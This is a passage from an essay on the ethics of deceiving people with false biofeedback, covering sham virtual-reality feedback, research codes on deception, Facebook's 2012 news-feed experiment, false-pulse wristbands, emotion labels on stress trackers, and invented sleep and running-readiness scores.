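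All three groups calmed down, and the two groups with a cloud did no better than the group without one. Heart rate fell by 7.39 beats per minute more with the automatic cloud than with the one that followed the students' breathing. That difference only just reached significance (p = 0.042), with 20 people in each group, and the students' own ratings of tension did not differ reliably. This is too little evidence to conclude that sham feedback is better, but the study gives no sign that the breathing sensor helped.

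Chittaro and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to their much richer virtual world. But the shams also differed. A cloud that moves steadily ten times a minute can guide breathing, whereas fog driven by another person's breathing hinders anyone trying to control it. Tinga and colleagues suggest that a slower cloud, at about six cycles a minute, might have worked even better.

The automatic cloud also has an ethical advantage. Tinga and colleagues told only the true-feedback group that the picture would change with their breathing, so the sham required no false statement about anyone's body. But this gave the groups different expectations from the start. The experiment's clearest falsehood was in the stress test, where the experimenter told every student who reached 870 that they were doing worse than the other participants, which cannot have been true of all of them.

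The 2024 study presented its deception partly through a story. A voice in the headset described magical crystals that synchronise with the user's "vital spirit", which no adult would mistake for a sensor reading. But the voice also warned that breathing too quickly damages the windmill, and four people in the sham group saw the windmill jam. Since a recording controlled their landscape, the fast breathing was presumably someone else's, so the story gave them a false correction of their own breathing.

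### What research codes require

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, reprinted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, sets two conditions for deceptive research. The study must have significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value, and researchers must have no feasible and effective way of doing it without deception. The standard also forbids deceiving people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data.

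A draft revision, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), keeps most of this but no longer requires the study's value to be significant, only that it could not be achieved without deception. Read literally, the draft would allow a trivial study that required deception. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reports that 66 groups commented on the draft, and the association was still discussing a "current draft" at its convention in August 2026.

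Other disciplines have different rules on deception. In *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016) explain that economists generally forbid it, mainly because participants who expect deception may behave differently in later experiments that don't use it. Under their professional code, computer scientists should be honest and trustworthy, but the code is aimed largely at people who build products. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) find that computer scientists have little guidance on deception outside the laboratory.

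Necessity is the hardest of the psychologists' conditions to judge for sham biofeedback, because it depends on what the researchers measure. Chittaro and Sioni wanted to know whether Andrew's mood seemed to match the player's. They could have told players that he sometimes followed their bodies and sometimes a recording, and asked them to say which was which. Players might then have tensed up on purpose to see what he did, but that would still be a good test of whether he responds. The 2024 study measured anxiety, which may depend on whether people believe the landscape is responding to them. Telling them about the sham could have changed their anxiety, so the case for deception is stronger there.

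Both Udine studies ended with a debriefing, though neither description of the procedure mentions offering participants the chance to withdraw their data. The content of the debriefing matters because false beliefs can persist after a vague one. One woman in the 2024 study, who received genuine feedback, said that failing to clear the fog or bring on the night had made her feel insecure. Someone in the sham group could leave with the same doubts, though unfounded, unless the researchers told her that the fog had been responding to another person's breathing.

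### Three ways of asking for consent

A researcher planning a sham-feedback study can ask for consent in at least three ways.

| Design | What participants hear beforehand | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Cover story | "The landscape will respond to your body." | That this may be false |
| Real or sham | "The landscape will respond either to your body or to a recording." | Which version they will get |
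| Authorised deception | "Some of what we tell you will be inaccurate. We will explain it afterwards." | What the inaccuracy is |

The cover story gives the cleanest comparison if participants believe it, because both groups then expect the landscape to respond and a difference between them can't come from different expectations. If some participants see through the story, the researchers must either keep them, which makes the result less clear, or exclude them and learn only about people who believed it. Participants have consented to the sensors, the headset and the time, but not to being misled. Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a discussion of the psychologists' rules from 1982, notes the difficulty that people might have refused to take part had they known the truth.

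Telling people that they may get real or sham feedback involves no lie, and it meets Korsgaard's test because participants know the plan and can refuse it. This is normal practice in drug trials. The psychologists' code has a similar rule for treatment research, which requires researchers to explain at the outset how they will assign people to treatment and control groups.

Warning participants about shams has a drawback, because they can check biofeedback more easily than a pill. In the 2024 landscape, the leaves stopped moving if a user with true feedback held her breath. A warning is likely to lead people to try this, and those who discover that they have the sham will no longer expect it to help. Heart rate and skin conductance are harder to test, so the design suits them better.

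Uncertainty can also change how participants respond. In 1988, Irving Kirsch and Lynne Weixel gave people decaffeinated coffee, telling some that it contained caffeine and others only that it might, and the two groups responded differently. A trial with the "real or sham" wording therefore measures how feedback affects people who are unsure whether it is real. That may be the more realistic test for a commercial stress tracker, since many customers doubt what it tells them.

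In 2005, Franklin Miller, David Wendler and Leora Swartzman proposed a compromise for placebo research called authorised deception, in which participants agree to be deceived without learning how. Krafft and colleagues note that even a strict reading of respect for persons, one of the founding principles of American research ethics, makes an exception for people who have consented to deception. On Korsgaard's account, authorised deception improves on the cover story because the participant knows that someone will mislead her and can leave.

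Even a participant who agrees in advance to be deceived gives rather limited consent if she doesn't know what the deception will be about. Someone who would happily be misled about the purpose of a memory test might object to being misled about her heart. Researchers could partly address this by promising to tell the truth about risks and by telling participants not to base health decisions on the readings. These assurances would reveal little about which readings were false.

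The scientific objection to a general warning is that it could make participants suspicious of everything, including the true feedback, or put off people who dislike deception. The evidence is limited but encouraging. In 2010, Martin and Katz found that adding authorised deception to the consent process did not change the size of the placebo effect on experimentally induced pain. If the same holds for biofeedback, leaving a cover story unannounced gives the researcher almost no benefit and would be hard to call necessary.

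### Facebook's altered news feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people as an experiment on their emotions. Software classified friends' posts as positive or negative by the words they contained, then withheld some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Control groups had posts withheld at random. The withheld posts remained visible on the friends' own pages. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

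People who saw fewer positive posts then used positive words slightly less often, by about one word in a thousand, and negative words slightly more often. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. By comparison, true and sham feedback in the 2024 virtual-reality study differed by 1.37 standard deviations in how accurate they seemed.

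Every post in the altered feeds was genuine, so this was not false feedback in the strict sense. It was at most deception by omission, which, according to Krafft and colleagues, researchers and participants in surveys consider less objectionable than an explicit falsehood. Yet participants in Udine knew they were in an experiment, had signed a consent form, could take off the headset and heard an explanation at the end, while Facebook's users had none of these safeguards.

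The published paper claimed that participants had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. This was consent in name only, because nobody could have learned from the policy that Facebook might make their friends seem happier or sadder for a week. *Forbes* later reported that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment.

According to Krafft and colleagues, critics in the outcry that followed mainly complained that Facebook had not asked for informed consent and that manipulating people's emotions might have harmed them. In July 2014, the journal published an expression of concern. It acknowledged that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US regulations on research with human participants, but said that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent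 and the right to opt out.

Kramer replied that the team had wanted to examine the common worry that seeing friends' good news makes people feel worse. He added that the effects were tiny. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and others defended the experiment in *Nature*. They pointed out that Facebook already filtered every feed without knowing how its choices affected people, and argued that if critics punished companies for publishing such tests, the companies would go on testing in secret.

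The point about secrecy is a good argument for publishing experiments, but it does not show that asking for consent was impossible. The argument that the effects were tiny is weaker. The paper itself had argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, where they could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. A few vulnerable users could also have reacted strongly even if the average effect was tiny.

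Krafft and colleagues explain that the Common Rule allows researchers to do without informed consent when the risk is extremely low and consent is difficult to obtain. Facebook could argue that the risk was low, but it would have struggled to show that consent was difficult to obtain, because it could display a message to every participant at login. It could have debriefed them the same way after the week-long experiment.

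## Wristbands that calm the wearer with a slower heartbeat

EmotionCheck is a watch-like wristband that taps the wearer's skin at the pace of a calm heart. Jean Costa built it as a graduate student at Cornell University, with colleagues from the People-Aware Computing Lab, for moments when someone is nervous but busy. A person giving a talk can't stop to do a breathing exercise or study a graph of her pulse, but she can feel a light tap while she speaks. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid* (2018) describes a version that starts vibrating when the wearer's heart speeds up, and then taps slightly more slowly than the heart is beating. Costa told the newspaper that wearers who aren't really thinking about the vibrations get the impression of feeling their own pulse, a false impression that his team relied on to calm them.

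### What the students in the experiment believed

*EmotionCheck* (Costa, Adams and colleagues, 2016), whose subtitle mentions "false feedback", won a best-paper award at that year's conference on pervasive and ubiquitous computing. The researchers tested the wristband on 67 university students who had to give a presentation, dividing them into four groups.

| Group | What the student felt | What the researchers said it was |
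|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Nothing | – |
| True pulse | Taps at the student's actual heart rate | The student's heartbeat |
| False pulse | 60 taps a minute | The student's heartbeat |
| Unexplained vibration | 60 taps a minute | They gave no explanation |

According to Sun and colleagues, students with the false pulse reported less anxiety than those with no feedback (p = 0.014) and less than those with the true pulse (p = 0.018). The true pulse was understandably no comfort, since most people's hearts race before a presentation. But neither comparison shows that the true pulse made students more anxious than no feedback did. The groups were small, averaging about 17 students each. The only measure was a questionnaire, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students with the false pulse were physically calmer too.

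Costa later worked on *BoostMeUp*, a smartwatch program that simulates a heart rate different from the wearer's own to improve thinking as well as mood. Seventy-two people took mathematics tests under high pressure. Those who felt slow pulses became less anxious, did better at the mathematics and showed more variation in the time between heartbeats, which often accompanies relaxation. Fast pulses had the opposite effects. Every participant felt pulses of some kind, so nobody knows how the slow group would have done with a watch that didn't pulse. If the results hold up, whoever sets the speed could lower a candidate's marks as well as raise them.

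Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, tested a commercial wristband called doppel, which pulses on the inside of the wrist with a double beat like a heart's. They told 52 volunteers that it was a new blood-pressure monitor and that some vibration would be normal. The volunteers rested for five minutes, then had five minutes to prepare a speech on animal research, which they expected to give to three or four strangers. For 25 of them, the band beat about 20% more slowly than their hearts had at rest, averaging 58 beats a minute compared with 76. For the other 27, the researchers switched it off after ten seconds.

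Anxiety, scored from 20 to 80, rose from 30.2 to 38.1 in volunteers who felt the beat and from 33.1 to 47.0 in those who didn't (p = 0.047). Skin conductance also rose less in the volunteers who felt the beat, but heart rate rose about as much in both groups. The experimenter knew which volunteers had a working band, and the paper lists the device's maker, Team Turquoise, among its authors' affiliations. Both are reasons to repeat the study independently.

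Older experiments with heartbeat sounds give mixed support. Shahidi and Baluch showed volunteers a video of a speech they had just given, and hearing a slowing heartbeat made them less anxious than silence did. A study of 60 speech-anxious students by Borkovec and colleagues is discouraging for a device that promises calm during a speech. It found no difference between any of the groups while the students were speaking. Those who had heard slowing or steady beats were less anxious than those who had heard a quickening one, but only afterwards.

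### Whether the lie is needed

If wearers would be just as calm knowing that the beat is artificial, there is no excuse for lying to them. Sun and colleagues think they would not be. They report that of the two EmotionCheck groups who felt 60 beats per minute, only the one told that it was their own heartbeat stayed calm. They conclude that it is "essential" to present feedback as the user's own bodily signal, which is advice to lie when the signal is false.

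EmotionCheck is weak evidence for that advice. The review reports no direct test of the false pulse against the unexplained vibration, which is the comparison that matters. A significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the other doesn't establish that the two groups differ. With 17 students in each group, the vibration could have had half the effect of the false pulse and still not reached significance.

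An unexplained vibration is also different from one that is honestly explained. A student who feels a buzz that nobody has mentioned has no reason to expect it to be calming, and may find it irritating. An honest explanation could be "This is an artificial beat, slower than yours, and many people find it soothing." EmotionCheck had no group that received an explanation like this.

The doppel experiment is better evidence that the lie is unnecessary. Azevedo and colleagues never told volunteers that the beat was their own, and it calmed them anyway. They did deceive the volunteers about blood pressure, to keep expectations from affecting the result. They suggest that the beat works by entrainment, in which the body's rhythms fall into step with an outside one, much as slow music can relax a listener. However, the volunteers' hearts did not follow the beat, so any entrainment must have happened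 elsewhere.

Participants may have mistaken the vibration for their own pulse, because they felt it on the inside of the wrist, from a supposed blood-pressure monitor. The researchers asked them afterwards about the speech and confirmed that they had believed in the monitor, but this doesn't establish whose heartbeat they thought they were feeling. No group felt a fast vibration or one without a heartbeat-like pattern, so the slowness may not have mattered. The product on sale needs no cover story, because its users measure their resting heart rate in an app and then choose the speed and strength of the beat themselves.

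A few other results suggest the same. Some of the men who rated photographs in the psychology laboratory responded to pulsing sounds they knew were not their heartbeats, provided they listened closely, and Tinga's meditating students relaxed with a cloud that did not respond to their breathing. Cornell's People-Aware Computing Lab has itself tried a more open approach. In an undated notice, *The CalmingMoments Recruiting for Participants*, it tells volunteers that they will wear a heart monitor for a week and that the study is about whether subtle vibration on the wrist helps with anxiety.

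Medicine has tested a similar idea with open-label placebos, pills that patients know contain no drug. In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave them to some of 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, explaining that placebos often help. After three weeks, 59% of those given the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those given none. The result relies on patients' own reports, and the patients knew whether they were taking pills. But the trial does show that people can be told the truth about a placebo and still hope it will help.

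A wristband may not work like the placebo pill once the wearer knows the truth. A patient can still reasonably think "this may help me" after the doctor has explained everything, but a false pulse depends on a belief that the explanation would remove. An open-label band would have to work through the soothing rhythm or the wearer's hope that it will help. A trial could measure how much of the effect depends on deception by giving two groups the same taps at 60 beats per minute, telling one group that the taps are their own pulse and the other that they are an artificial rhythm that people find calming. Until someone runs this trial, a company can't know whether it has to deceive wearers for the band to work.

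### Calming people with the truth

Telch, Valentiner and colleagues (2000) came close to comparing a real heartbeat with an openly artificial one in *The facilitative effects of heart-rate feedback*, the experiment with claustrophobic students described earlier. The researchers screened more than 5,300 psychology students to find the 54 who took part, and the chamber was a dark corridor more than 11 metres long and 57 centimetres wide. Some students heard their own hearts, while others heard a steady 90 tones a minute and knew that these were just paced tones. The researchers asked both groups to concentrate on the sounds.

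Students who had listened to their own hearts were less afraid afterwards, and more of them could stand in the corridor for two minutes with only moderate fear. The pattern was similar three weeks later. The advantage was clear in the corridor where they had practised (p < 0.001) but was not statistically significant in a small unlit lift (p < 0.09), even on a lenient one-sided test. The study is therefore weaker evidence that the benefit carries over to other places.

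Telch and colleagues had expected the tones to help students in two ways. Hearing a racing heart would fully arouse the fear, and hearing it gradually slow would then show that the fear was passing while the corridor stayed the same. The results did not support the first idea, but students who heard their hearts did lose more of their fear from one visit to the next. If hearing the heart slow down is what helps, a band that taps at 60 beats a minute from the start takes that evidence away.

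This doesn't prove that accurate feedback works better than an artificial calming rhythm, since 90 tones a minute is hardly soothing. The two devices also serve different purposes. Telch's students had half an hour to get used to something harmless, whereas an EmotionCheck wearer may have to start speaking in two minutes.

Recent work with true heartbeats is less impressive. Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, criticise EmotionCheck and BoostMeUp for relying on "deceptive or non–real-time inputs". Their own system uses a Fitbit to make the wearer's actual heartbeat easier to feel. They describe their experiment as, to their knowledge, the first on the emotional effects of such synchronised feedback, although Telch had published one 25 years earlier. Thirty people watched frightening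 and amusing film clips with real feedback, sham feedback or none, and rated their mood before and after each clip for pleasantness (valence) and excitement (arousal). The researchers then calculated how far the mood had moved:

disturbance = √((change in valence)² + (change in arousal)²)

A viewer whose valence fell by 3 points and whose arousal rose by 4 would have a disturbance score of 5. The formula ignores the direction of change, so a viewer who became more relaxed would also count as disturbed. Real heartbeats reduced disturbance during the frightening clips, mainly in people who usually pay attention to their bodies. But the researchers made many comparisons, which raises the odds that one will look significant by chance, and the effect was no longer significant after they corrected for this.

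A wearer can also calm herself by breathing slowly, without any information about her heart. Laborde (2021), in *Psychophysiological effects of slow-paced breathing at six cycles per minute*, tested 112 people and found that slow breathing had the same effects whether or not they could see heart feedback. A wristband could tap out that rhythm and be openly presented as a breathing guide. It would demand more of the wearer than EmotionCheck does, because she would have to breathe along, which is difficult while talking.

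### Arguments about the benefit

The case for a false pulse is strongest when these alternatives have failed. Suppose a student dreads seminars. She knows how to breathe slowly but forgets when her turn comes, and hearing her real heartbeat makes her panic. A band tapping 60 beats per minute could keep her calm through ten minutes of speaking without distracting her from the subject. Some musicians and speakers calm themselves with beta-blockers, which actually slow the heart and can have side effects. If the band helps her as much as a pill would, her friends may wonder what she would gain from learning that the pulse is false.

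Whether this is paternalism depends partly on who decided that she should wear the band. If she bought it to feel calmer, she chose the goal, and the maker decided only that she should reach it through a false belief. That is a smaller intrusion than choosing the goal too, but she could still reasonably resent it. If her university hands out the bands as pulse monitors because it wants calmer students and better marks, it has chosen both the goal and the means. It also has to guess which students would rather be calm than informed, and people judge well-meaning liars harshly when the liars have to guess what the other person would prefer.

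Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, distinguishes influence from manipulation, in which the person influenced has no access to the influencer's real reasons, as when Iago lies to Othello. If you tell a friend that you would like to run more but hate running alone, and she texts one morning to invite you, she is influencing you, but you know why. A wristband sold as a slow, soothing beat is like that text message, whereas one sold as a pulse monitor conceals the reason for its taps. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Klenk, Farina adds that manipulation does not require malice and can come from carelessness about whether people can see what is influencing them.

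Costa's remark about wearers who aren't really thinking suggests a defence against this. The taps may calm people as background music does, without anyone reasoning from a false belief. But if the effect doesn't depend on belief, the maker has no need to lie and could just as well print the truth on the box.

*Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) offers a way to criticise such devices as a class. It assesses 134 interactive systems by how well they help people to pause, interpret and decide for themselves. Each system receives 0, 1 or 2 points on seven dimensions, including who controls the pace and how much room the system leaves for the user's own interpretation. A false pulse leaves little room for interpretation, because the wearer doesn't know there is anything to interpret. Only 20 of the 134 systems met the definition of reflective computing, and none scored strongly on every dimension.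 Systems that let people set the pace scored markedly higher, which favours a band with an adjustable beat, such as doppel, over one that starts tapping when it detects a faster heartbeat.

Akhtar acknowledges judging systems by a standard they were not built to meet. Someone about to walk on stage may want to reflect less, and it would be odd to fault a device for helping her do so at her request. The criticism has more force once she is off stage and trying to work out how nervous she was, because apart from her memory she has only a record of taps that carried no information about her state.

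#### What the wearer may fail to learn

Another worry is that people who rely on a false signal to stay calm will stop practising other ways of managing their feelings. Farina argues that autonomy depends on knowing one's own emotional habits, because people use that knowledge to decide what to seek out and what to avoid. After a term with EmotionCheck, the student might wrongly conclude that seminars no longer make her heart race. She might then sign up to speak at a conference without the band and find her heart racing in front of 200 people.

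True feedback, by contrast, can prompt people to practice calming themselves. *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology*, a pilot trial with autistic children, tested a display called the Anxiety Meter under stress that researchers induced in the laboratory. The children had to know they were becoming anxious before they could respond, and those who used the display were more likely to begin a calming strategy, such as deep breathing. Their heart rates also rose less than the comparison group's.

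This shows that accurate information can help people learn, but it doesn't show that a false pulse makes them forget. The EmotionCheck and doppel experiments each centered on a single presentation or speech, which is far too short to reveal lost skills. The band could also help people learn, since a student who gives five good talks while wearing it may find that an audience is nothing to fear and remember that when she takes it off. A company could test for either effect by asking long-term users to give a talk without the band and comparing them with people who never had one.

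#### When a fast heart means something else

A heart can race because of nerves, but also because of fever, too much coffee or an abnormal rhythm. Someone who feels a flutter in her chest and checks her wristband will feel a steady, slow beat. If the band is fixed at 60 beats a minute, it is off by 10 when her pulse is 70 and by 80 when her pulse is 140, so it misleads her most when she most needs an accurate reading.

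The doppel results suggest that this can happen even when the band works as intended, because the volunteers felt calmer while their hearts sped up as much as anyone's. That is harmless and perhaps ideal for a healthy person preparing a speech, but the maker cannot know that every customer is healthy. It could program the band to stop tapping and show the true heart rate whenever it passes some limit, which would deal with the most dangerous cases. The wearer would still miss a moderately fast pulse that persists for weeks, which she might otherwise mention to her doctor.

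### Choosing in advance to be misled

One proposed compromise is to let the wearer authorise the deception. When she sets up the band, she agrees that it may sometimes tap more slowly than her heart beats, without alerting her. Adar's condition for benevolent deception was that the user should have chosen the goal. This compromise goes further because she also chooses the method. Some researchers use a similar form of authorised deception, but their studies end with a debriefing, whereas someone may wear the band for years.

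The first difficulty is that the wearer may remember agreeing to the deception. Suppose her heart beats at a restful 60 beats a minute before one talk in ten and races before the other nine. She sets the band to tap a false 60 before one talk in five, chosen at random, and her true pulse before the rest. Over 100 talks, she will feel slow taps about 28 times, and her heart will be racing on about 18 of those occasions. If she thinks about it, she should therefore disbelieve the slow taps whenever she feels them. For slow taps to be right more often than wrong, she would have to limit the deception to fewer than one talk in nine, and then it would hardly ever help her.

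A wearer who has agreed that the taps may be false will rarely work out how likely that is while walking to a lectern. She may half forget the agreement, or feel soothed before she remembers it. This compromise works best for someone who stays calm even when vaguely aware that the taps may be false. But she is also the person most likely to be soothed by a band that is open about every tap, so a company should try that before asking her to authorise any deception.

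Suppose that it fails and she still wants to be misled. The model for such a choice is Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He told the crew to ignore any later order to release him. They were right to do so, because he had foreseen exactly what would happen, the song took away his judgement while it lasted, and untying him would have killed him.

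A wearer who later changes her mind has a much better claim to be heard. She might agree to false taps in September, then feel her heart pounding on the stairs in March and wonder whether the band is right. Her judgement is intact, she has a reason to want the truth that she didn't foresee in September, and learning it would at worst give her an anxious afternoon. It would be wrong to hold her to the earlier choice. Even when she is nervous before a talk, a wearer can still decide that she would rather know.

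The wearer's advance choice can therefore excuse the maker for not showing her real heart rate unprompted, but not for showing her a false one when she asks for the truth. In practice, the band needs a button that always shows the real heart rate and switches off the false taps for the rest of the day. The button also brings the band much closer to meeting Korsgaard's test, since the wearer knows the plan in general terms and can stop it at any time. If she presses the button so often that the false pulse never has a chance to calm her, she has changed her mind about being misled, and the maker should not make the button harder to find.

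## Stress, sleep and readiness scores that tell people how they are

Someone wearing a wristband that taps out a false pulse has to decide for herself what the pulse means. Many watches and rings now interpret the body's signals for their wearers, turning heart rate, movement and sweat into verdicts such as "stressed", "slept badly" or "ready to train". Someone who doubts a pulse reading has little to check it against, but she can compare the word "stressed" with how she feels. Even so, many people in experiments have accepted false verdicts about their own mood.

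### Two labels for the same sweat

*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), by Victoria Hollis and colleagues, began with a survey of 188 people. Respondents were keen on devices that track stress and emotion automatically, and many expected such devices to measure their emotional experience objectively. Hollis's doctoral dissertation, *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (2018), draws on the same survey to explain what they wanted from the devices. People who chose a calorie tracker mostly wanted to reach a goal or improve something. Of those who chose an emotion tracker, 63.3% mainly wanted to understand themselves better or to see how their moods related to other things. One wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions". Giving these people a false label, even a pleasant one, deprives them of the understanding they wanted.

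In the second part of the study, 64 people used a system that displayed their skin conductance. The system presented the data to one group as a sign of being "alert and engaged", to another as a sign of being "stressed", and to a third without any interpretation. The labels significantly changed how participants judged their own emotions. Participants described how they had tested the system, but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their feelings.

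People sweat when they are excited as well as when they are afraid, so each label was a framing of real data rather than an invented reading. An earlier pilot study, *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018), used no such data. It asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter supposedly showed how positive or negative their writing was, but it actually moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction, whenever they typed a word of more than four letters.

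The median rating of the gauge's accuracy was 5 out of 7. One participant typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and took this as a sign that it understood the words. A random gauge would rise both times about one time in four. Another participant excused a poor reading by saying they "did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as though the gauge had detected the real mood behind their words. The sample was tiny, and four of the 12 participants were contacts of the researchers who helped fix faults in the design. Still, it is striking that so many found something to agree with in a random gauge.

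Explaining how a system works may not solve the problem. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied a working emotion detector and found that explanations made some users think it was more accurate and others think it was less accurate.

### Authority over one's own feelings

People are ordinarily the final authority on whether they are bored, worried or in pain, though they can be wrong. If a man shouts that he isn't angry, his wife can point to the shouting, and he may think about it and admit that she is right. A watch that displays "stressed" gives its wearer a conclusion but no evidence to consider.

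The wearer's authority rests partly on evidence that nobody else has, such as her knowledge that she was thinking about her sister's wedding when her pulse rose. It also rests on the idea that interpreting her feelings is her business, just as Kantians hold that a decision about her life belongs to her even if she decides badly. A false label interferes with both. It gives her bad evidence, and it may persuade her to disregard good evidence of her own.

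A sensor can detect sweat on a user's hand before she notices it, and she should usually trust that reading. But it cannot detect that she is dreading a meeting, so a company should not use the sensor's accuracy in measuring sweat to support a claim about dread.

Outside the laboratory, people do not always believe a device over their own feelings. In a field study reported in *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), smartwatch users who were certain about their feelings trusted themselves when the watch showed something different. Some of the people interviewed for *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (2021) tried to work out what their stress trackers measured. One noticed that his stress value stayed normal during exercise although his heart rate was high. Another was puzzled that the stress value vanished around noon each day. Few users could have guessed that the devices recorded stress only when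 the wearer was still.

People therefore seem most likely to defer to the watch when they are unsure how they feel, and such people are an obvious market for a device sold as a way to find out. If they always trust the watch over their own impressions, they may also get less practice at noticing their feelings and become easier to mislead, though this is conjecture.

### Whether a kinder label can become true

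A defender of the "alert and engaged" label might say there was no hidden fact for the label to misstate, since on some theories interpretation is part of what makes an emotion. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* quotes the theorist Deborah Gould, who describes affect as an unnamed bodily intensity and emotion as what that intensity becomes in the flow of living.

Suppose a student has damp palms before a seminar and hasn't decided what they mean. Her watch displays "engaged". She starts thinking about the point she wants to make instead of the people who will hear it, and a minute later she is engaged. Nothing supported the label when it appeared, but it became true because she believed it.

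I think this can happen, but it excuses less than the defender needs.

The label can help form a feeling only while the feeling is unsettled. Someone who has just had bad news from a hospital will not start to feel engaged because her watch displays the word "engaged". In the *Data-Expectation Gap* study, some users felt better after seeing data more positive than their mood, but a few felt that the watch had invalidated their negative emotions.

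Even when the label comes true, the company has misled the student about its evidence, because it presented engagement as something its sensors had detected. And if telling people they are engaged can make them engaged, then telling them they are stressed can also cause stress, and the company shares responsibility for the stress that its false alarms cause.

Feeling stressed can also be useful. A nurse whose watch shows "engaged" through every double shift may come to feel engaged, and keep accepting shifts that are wearing her out.

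If a kinder interpretation helps, a company can offer it openly. In 2010, Jeremy Jamieson and colleagues reported that reappraising arousal improved people's performance on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. A watch could display "Your skin conductance has risen. Some people find it helps to read this as excitement." Hollis and colleagues suggest that designers could exploit framing effects, but also that they should involve users more actively in interpreting their emotions. The second suggestion is much easier to defend because it leaves the wearer free to disagree.

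### False reports of a night's sleep

The argument about interpretation doesn't apply to sleep. How someone interprets her night can't change how long she slept, and she couldn't track the time while she was asleep.

Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, misled students about their sleep in two experiments with 164 participants in all. Each student first rated how deeply they had slept. The deceived groups then had a five-minute lesson on REM sleep, which supposedly takes up 20% to 25% of a normal night. The experimenter said that people who get less tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory. The experimenter then attached electrodes, pretended to calculate the previous night's REM sleep from the student's heart rate, pulse and brainwaves, and announced a figure of either 16.2% or 28.7%.

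The experimenter also told the students that people's own reports have little to do with how well they sleep. This was meant to make them rely less on their own judgement, so the deception directly targeted their self-knowledge. Of the students, 88% said they had believed the story completely.

In the main test, students heard a digit every 1.6 seconds and had to add each one to the digit before it. The second experiment included three more tests.

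| Test | Told they slept badly | Told they slept well | Published adult average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, first experiment | 22.13 | 34.81 | 36.00 |
| Adding digits, second experiment | 26.19 | 32.24 | 36.00 |
| Listing words that begin with a given letter | 43.85 | 51.00 | 43.51 |
| Matching symbols to numbers | 59.81 | 64.21 | 61.93 |
| Repeating a string of digits | 7.07 | 7.34 | 6.00 |

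The false report significantly predicted scores on the tests of adding digits and listing words, but not on the other two tests. The students' own ratings of their sleep did not predict how well they added.

The experimenter in the first experiment knew what each student had been told. In the second, someone who didn't know gave the tests, and the gap in scores for adding digits shrank from 12.7 points to 6.1, so part of the original effect may have come from the experimenter. Draganich and Erdal used two control groups in the second experiment to argue that students were not simply doing what the researchers expected, but neither group received a false report, so their results cannot show whether students who did were playing along. They also compare the deceived students with published averages rather than with their own control groups, so it is hard to tell whether bad news lowered scores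 or good news raised them.

The Conversation's *Think positively about sleep by all means* says the reasoning has "many holes" and notes that real sleep loss slows reactions and disturbs hormones, metabolism and immunity. Those effects matter to anyone tempted to substitute a flattering score for sleep.

#### Later experiments

Other researchers have tested the idea without repeating the study exactly. *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020) describes an experiment in which 16 healthy people had eight hours in bed one night and five the next. Researchers altered the speed of a clock so that some of them misjudged how long they had been in bed. The paper reports that this belief affected cognitive performance, though the analysis was exploratory and the group very small.

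People with insomnia may be more vulnerable to reports about their sleep. In *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, Semler and Harvey (2005) told 22 people with insomnia on three mornings that they had slept well or badly. Participants functioned worse after being told they had slept badly, although motion sensors showed no difference in how they had slept.

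*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), by Gavriloff and colleagues, came closer to everyday use of a sleep tracker. Sixty-three people with insomnia wore a watch that gave them an invented report on their sleep at the time they normally got up. By evening, the 32 with bad reports rated themselves 0.79 standard deviations less alert and 0.55 sleepier than the 31 with good reports. On a reaction-time test, the difference was only 0.12 and not significant, whereas the students who had to add digits had performed measurably worse.

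A single bad score may do little to people who sleep well. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, recruited 54 healthy sleepers to keep sleep diaries, which they were told would help develop a scoring algorithm. After a week, the researchers emailed each of them a score of either 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or 22 with an unhappy one. The two groups did not differ in how much their minds raced at bedtime or in how they said they slept over the following week. The study did not test how alert people felt the next day, so it doesn't contradict the result in people with insomnia. The researchers also couldn't tell how long anyone had looked at the email, and they sent only one score, whereas a real tracker would deliver a new one every morning.

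### Invented readiness scores for runners

Sports watches also predict how well the wearer will perform. Carnes (2026), in *Are Predictive Metrics by Wearables "Unproductive"?*, tested such predictions on 19 recreational runners, who each ran three 5-kilometre time trials. Before each run, a fake prototype device appeared to analyse the runner's recovery, then followed a script to give a good verdict, a bad verdict or none.

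| Measure | Good verdict | Bad verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived effort in the second kilometre | 13.8 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Time for the fourth kilometre (seconds) | 337 | 342 | 346 |
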